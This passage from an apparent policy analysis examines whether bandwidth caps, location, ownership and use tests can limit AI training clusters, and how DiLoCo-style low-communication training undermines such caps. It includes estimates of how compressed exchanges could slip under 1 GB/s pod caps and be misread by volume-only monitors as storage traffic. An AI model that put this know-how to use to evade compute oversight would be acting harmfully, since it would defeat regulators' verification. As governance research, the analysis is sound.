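| Location | one data centre | no condition | sharing a site is sufficient | one data centre, or several linked ones |
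| Owner or customer | no condition | no condition | no condition | headquarters in a listed country |
| Use | no condition | no condition | working together is sufficient | recommendation systems exempt |

Bandwidth is the only one of these criteria that describes what makes separate chips into a cluster. A bandwidth limit doesn't affect someone who owns thousands of chips but runs them separately, and officials can apply it without knowing who the customer is or what the software does. But the right limit depends on the size of the groups of chips and the training method. The two large halls gained nothing from a single 100 Gbit/s link, while two groups of 16 chips could train together at full speed with a twelfth of that bandwidth, counting both directions. A fixed number in a treaty or regulation therefore can't be right for both cases.

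Location is much easier to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, and it is harder to move chips unnoticed than to change a switch setting. The criterion works well in the draft agreement, which counts any chips that share a site, but it worked badly in the executive order, which exempted any chips that didn't. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. It also notes that few companies make the chips, so officials can follow them from the factory.

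An ownership test works no matter how the machines are connected, and it suits a government that mainly cares who gets the computing power. Cloud companies already need to know whom they are billing. The remote-access rule also requires them to investigate customers' direct and indirect owners. Export lawyers are used to this task, although a company that hides its ownership well can still pass. The test does not limit cluster size in general, since an American developer can connect as many chips as it likes. The rule's treatment of five countries with a high risk of diversion also depends on who the company is. Chips for Malaysia or Singapore now need a licence, but *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for companies with US headquarters if they file monthly reports.

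Rules based on use come closest to what regulators worry about, and they let regulators leave harmless work alone. Stan reports that the remote-access rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which can need large numbers of GPUs. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot install chips for a permitted purpose and then freely switch them to a prohibited one. Such a switch is hard to notice, because a cluster that ranks videos can start training a language model as soon as someone loads different software, while every chip and cable stays in its declared place.

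## Training methods that need little communication

Even when every exit from a pod obeys its bandwidth cap, no chip is compromised, and every cable is declared, the cap restrains training only if training needs to send more data between pods than the cap allows. The earlier estimates assumed that it does, because chips in ordinary data parallelism exchange complete gradients after every step. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that exchange far less data, and several teams have used them to train models over long-distance links.

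### How DiLoCo works

The idea comes from federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many phones or other devices when privacy rules or slow connections prevent anyone from collecting the data in one place. Each device trains its own copy of the model for a while, and a server averages the copies. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted this to language models and called their method DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. Each participant is a group of chips instead of a phone, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. The method works like this:

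1. All groups start with the same parameters, and each receives a different share of the training text.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps with an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. During this time it exchanges nothing with the other groups.
3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved, and the groups average these changes.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. All groups continue from the result.

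If θ stands for the shared parameters at the last exchange and θ₁ to θ_M for the parameters that the M groups have reached since, the average in step 3 is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M.

The groups could adopt the average of their copies instead of using an outer optimiser. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, reports that the 2023 experiments produced much better models when the outer optimiser had momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

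If the copies of a model synchronize only once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. But the copies drift apart between synchronizations, and the average of several good models is not always a good model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to two people descending parallel valleys separated by a hill, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill.

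DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between groups. Inside each group the chips still communicate at every step, so a group training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need a network as fast as the one DeepSeek had at its single site. DiLoCo therefore matters for caps on the traffic leaving a pod, but it doesn't make it easier to avoid a limit on the speed of each chip's links, like the one that produced the H800.

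### Compression, partial exchange and delay

The original DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak, because all the data still moves at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late, which makes little difference to the model's quality.

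Later methods also compress the changes before sending them. When Google's researchers sent each value as 4 bits instead of 16, the model's error on new text rose by 0.09 per cent. With 2 bits it rose by 32 per cent, which they considered unacceptable.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compressed much further without a comparable loss. For every 4,096 parameters, each group sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 73 times less than sending gradients at two bytes per parameter. Each group keeps a running record of what it has not sent and adds most of it to the next round, which is probably why 2 bits were enough here.

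Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, tolerates slow or broken groups. A central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for stragglers, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups kept 88 per cent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the method further by letting the groups' copies of the model differ slightly even after an exchange. The paper reports that this keeps the chips much busier, but with a trade-off against training stability.

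### The largest runs

In May 2026, Rahman described Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone could join or leave during the run. An average of 17 participants contributed to each exchange.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth per group | Time spent computing |
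|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | internet connections | 82% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 0.5 Gbit/s in, 0.11 out, as stated | 94.5% |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 | 24 | 2–5 Gbit/s | nearly all |

The bandwidth stated for Covenant-72B, 0.5 Gbit/s, is hard to reconcile with its reported communication time. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one participant's update is about 2 GB. Each participant downloads updates from up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 0.5 Gbit/s, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. That time would be roughly right if each of a participant's eight GPUs had its own 0.5 Gbit/s. Each participant would then have about 4 Gbit/s, or 0.5 GB/s, which is still only half of the 1 GB/s that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested for a sealed pod.

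Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 per cent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). The models learned from different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training method. By Rahman's figures, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and an eightieth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

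An earlier open project, the 40-billion-parameter model Psyche Consilience (2025), had much worse results. It was trained with a different method, which exchanges compressed updates after every step. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, it scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

Google's experiments are better evidence about quality because the researchers trained the same models with DiLoCo and with ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained by eight groups averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 under ordinary training. At 9 billion parameters, DiLoCo was 0.2 points ahead on text and 0.9 behind on images. However, the same paper cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

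For the 12-billion-parameter run, Google spread the eight groups over four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The full paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning conventional training over such distances would arrange for more bandwidth. The run was also about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre, which is a more telling comparison.

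### Two pods at 1 GB/s

In the earlier example of two sealed pods of 256 H100s, a second pod was worth having only if each pod processed more than 34 million tokens per step. The threshold was T > S/(3B), where S is a pod's computing speed and B its external bandwidth. If the pods exchange data only every H steps and compress it by a factor of c, the condition becomes

T > S/(3BcH).

With H = 30 and no compression, the threshold falls to 1.1 million tokens. With Covenant-72B's compression (c = 73), it falls to about 16,000, far fewer than developers would use anyway.

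The table applies this to the same 400-billion-parameter model, with one million tokens per pod in each step. The last column ignores any loss of quality.

| Exchange | Computing between exchanges | Exchange time at 1 GB/s | Speed compared with one pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| every step, uncompressed | 23 s | 800 s | 0.06 times |
| every 30 steps, uncompressed | 703 s | 800 s | 0.94 times |
| every 30 steps, 4 bits | 703 s | 200 s | 1.6 times |
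| every 30 steps, 4 bits, while computing | 703 s | 200 s, hidden | 2 times |
| every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B | 703 s | 11 s | nearly 2 times |

Infrequent exchange alone only brings the pods close to breaking even. They process 60 million tokens between exchanges, about as many as DeepSeek used in one batch, so the traffic per token is the same as with a very large batch. The advantage over a large batch is that each pod updates its model 30 times between exchanges instead of once. Adding compression or overlap makes the second pod worthwhile.

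Google estimates that, for a 5-billion-parameter model trained at two sites with one-second steps, ordinary training needs 104 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 90 per cent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.7 Gbit/s, or 0.43 Gbit/s with 4-bit compression. The Bureau's cap of 1 GB/s would allow 8 Gbit/s, which is enough for Decoupled DiLoCo but not for ordinary training.

A regulator would have to lower the cap to about 16 MB/s (124 Mbit/s) to make the second pod useless again, or to half that if the pods exchange data while computing. Rahman modelled many small groups on ordinary internet connections and likewise found that the cost of training rises steeply only when bandwidth falls to tens of megabits per second.

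The tighter caps for treaty pods are more effective against these methods, though less effective than they appeared. For two pods of 128 H100s, a cap of 43 Mbit/s slowed conventional data parallelism a hundredfold. With Covenant-72B's method, the same pods would take only about two and a half times as long as with unlimited links. At 3 Mbit/s, barely enough for the text that a busy pod of B200s generates, they would take about 22 times as long.

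The physical switch that opens a fast connection every 48 hours remains a fairly strong restriction. One of these pods would take about 3,700 training steps between openings, 37 times the longest interval in the runs above. Model copies that train alone for that long may drift too far apart to average well, but none of those runs tested an interval that long.

Traffic monitoring also becomes less reliable. In the example of two declared clusters with an undeclared path between them, conventional gradient traffic averaged about 20 GB/s each way. With Covenant-72B's method, the clusters would exchange about 15 MB/s. That is still about 20 times the volume of text they could generate, but it adds up to only 1.3 terabytes a day, less than one saved copy of a large training run. A monitor that measures only volume could easily misclassify it as ordinary storage traffic.

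### Memory, quality and many groups

Each pod has to hold a complete copy of the model, along with its gradients and optimiser state. In the configurations Rahman considers, this takes about 14 to 16 bytes per parameter. At 16 bytes, the 400-billion-parameter model needs 6.4 terabytes, which fits easily into the 20 terabytes of memory in 256 H100s. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would not fit into 256 H100s but would fit into 256 Rubin GPUs.

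Developers could use pipeline parallelism to split a larger model over several pods, but the pods would then have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and compressing those results reduces quality more. In Rahman's model, splitting the work into eight pipeline stages could waste 44 per cent of the computing under cautious assumptions.

The loss of quality with many groups is harder to estimate. Rahman expresses it as wasted computing and finds that it depends mainly on the number of groups. Two groups do as much useful work as about 1.6 groups would without the loss, and 101 groups do only as much as 26. Rahman's groups are much smaller than a 256-chip pod and train smaller models, and the loss should shrink as models grow. Google found no clear loss with eight groups. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model kept its text score, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6.

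Part of the difficulty is that plain averaging largely cancels out the groups' changes. Google's researchers found that these changes point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of M changes is only about 1/√M as long as each one. The researchers instead averaged the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which raised the image score with 16 groups from 28.2 to 33.6.

A frontier developer would need far more groups than anyone has yet reported. Splitting a cluster of 100,000 H100s into pods of 256 chips would create 391 groups, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B had. Rahman's formulas for lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide at this scale. Faster chips reduce the problem, since about 98 pods of Rubin GPUs would match the H100 cluster's peak computing power.

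The traffic to each pod can also grow with the number of pods. If each of 391 pods downloaded every other pod's update, as Covenant-72B's participants did, 4.3 terabytes would arrive at each pod per exchange. At 1 GB/s this would take 71 minutes, six times as long as the computing between exchanges. A cap on outgoing data alone would not cause this delay. Google's central synchroniser avoids most of the growth by combining the updates before returning the result. It runs on ordinary processors, so a limit on AI chips would not cover it.

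Replacing a failed pod would disrupt training only slightly. In Google's design, a new group first copies data from another group, about three times the size of the model's parameters, or 2.4 terabytes here. That would take 40 minutes at 1 GB/s, and the other pods could keep training.

### Reinforcement learning

All these runs were pre-training runs, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating answers. Rahman treats reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as easier to distribute than pre-training, and their network traffic supports this.

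Suppose one pod trains the 400-billion-parameter model and other pods generate answers for it. Together, 256 B200s can generate 0.7 MB of text per second, less than a thousandth of the 1 GB/s cap. The generating pods also need regular copies of the improved model, which take much more bandwidth. Each copy is 800 GB and takes 13 minutes to send. If the training pod sends one every hour, the others work with a slightly outdated model, which some training methods tolerate better than others.

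A cap of 16 MB/s would be a more serious obstacle. Sending the parameters would take 14 hours unless the developer compressed them or sent only the changes. The answers would still pass through easily.

### Whether the limits will last

Some people who support limits on connections are also sceptical of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixed sets of chips as one part of a system for pausing AI development worldwide. Yet Ansari quotes the paper as calling the long-term usefulness of such limits "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth, a figure that Google's results support.

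Ansari also cites a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This goes too far for pre-training, because Covenant-72B's participants needed at least eight B200s each, and a government can restrict the sale of those chips however they are networked. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) similarly argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that export controls remain relevant. They distinguish distributed training, in which one developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers. A bandwidth cap mainly addresses distributed training. Decentralised training also leaves a regulator with no single operator to order to stop.

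Rahman considers caps on the internet bandwidth of secret sites, which could be anywhere, too easy to evade because a government cannot stop people from buying fast broadband. This objection does not apply to a cap built into the chips or the pod, which would work on any connection. Rahman prefers to track chips, encourage whistleblowers and limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing power.

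The argument for bandwidth limits is that the best models still come from tightly connected clusters. O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication "a key requirement" for training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers bandwidth limits relatively promising, although it lists progress in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. The pods it describes would have much slower outside links than the Bureau's. If such a cap makes training 22 times slower, a three-month run would take more than five years. Inspectors and whistleblowers would have more time to expose it, and newer chips and methods would probably overtake it before it finished.

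A regulator could also make the pods smaller. The draft agreement of November 2025 would allow unmonitored groups of up to 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that a group of 16 can train a model of about 91 billion parameters without splitting it between groups. Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 6,250 such groups. However, smaller pods would exclude many more legitimate users, and Rahman still expects distributed training across groups of this size to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations.

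On balance, the sceptics are right that a cap of 1 GB/s on pods of 256 chips would now do little to stop a developer from combining a handful of pods. The cap made sense in October 2023, a month before the DiLoCo paper appeared. Much slower links and smaller pods would still hinder a frontier run, mainly because nobody has shown that low-communication methods work with hundreds of groups, though one successful experiment could remove that obstacle.

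### The missing threshold

In April 2026 Ansari reported that the literature contained no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. In a study published the following month, Rahman models how the cost of training depends on bandwidth, but does not examine how much bandwidth other users need. The study also covers small sites connected over the internet rather than pods with built-in caps.

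The estimates above suggest why it is difficult to set a bandwidth cap that limits training across pods without blocking other uses. A cap of 16 MB/s would cancel the benefit of a second 256-chip pod under Covenant-72B's method and still leave ample bandwidth for generated text. But loading a 400-billion-parameter model would take 14 hours, and saving the full state of a training run outside the pod would take more than four days. Scientific simulations that exchange large amounts of data between pods would be impossible in practice. Regulators could exempt encrypted storage or allow occasional fast transfers, but each exemption would need its own enforcement. The right cap would also change with pod size, chip speed and improvements in compression.
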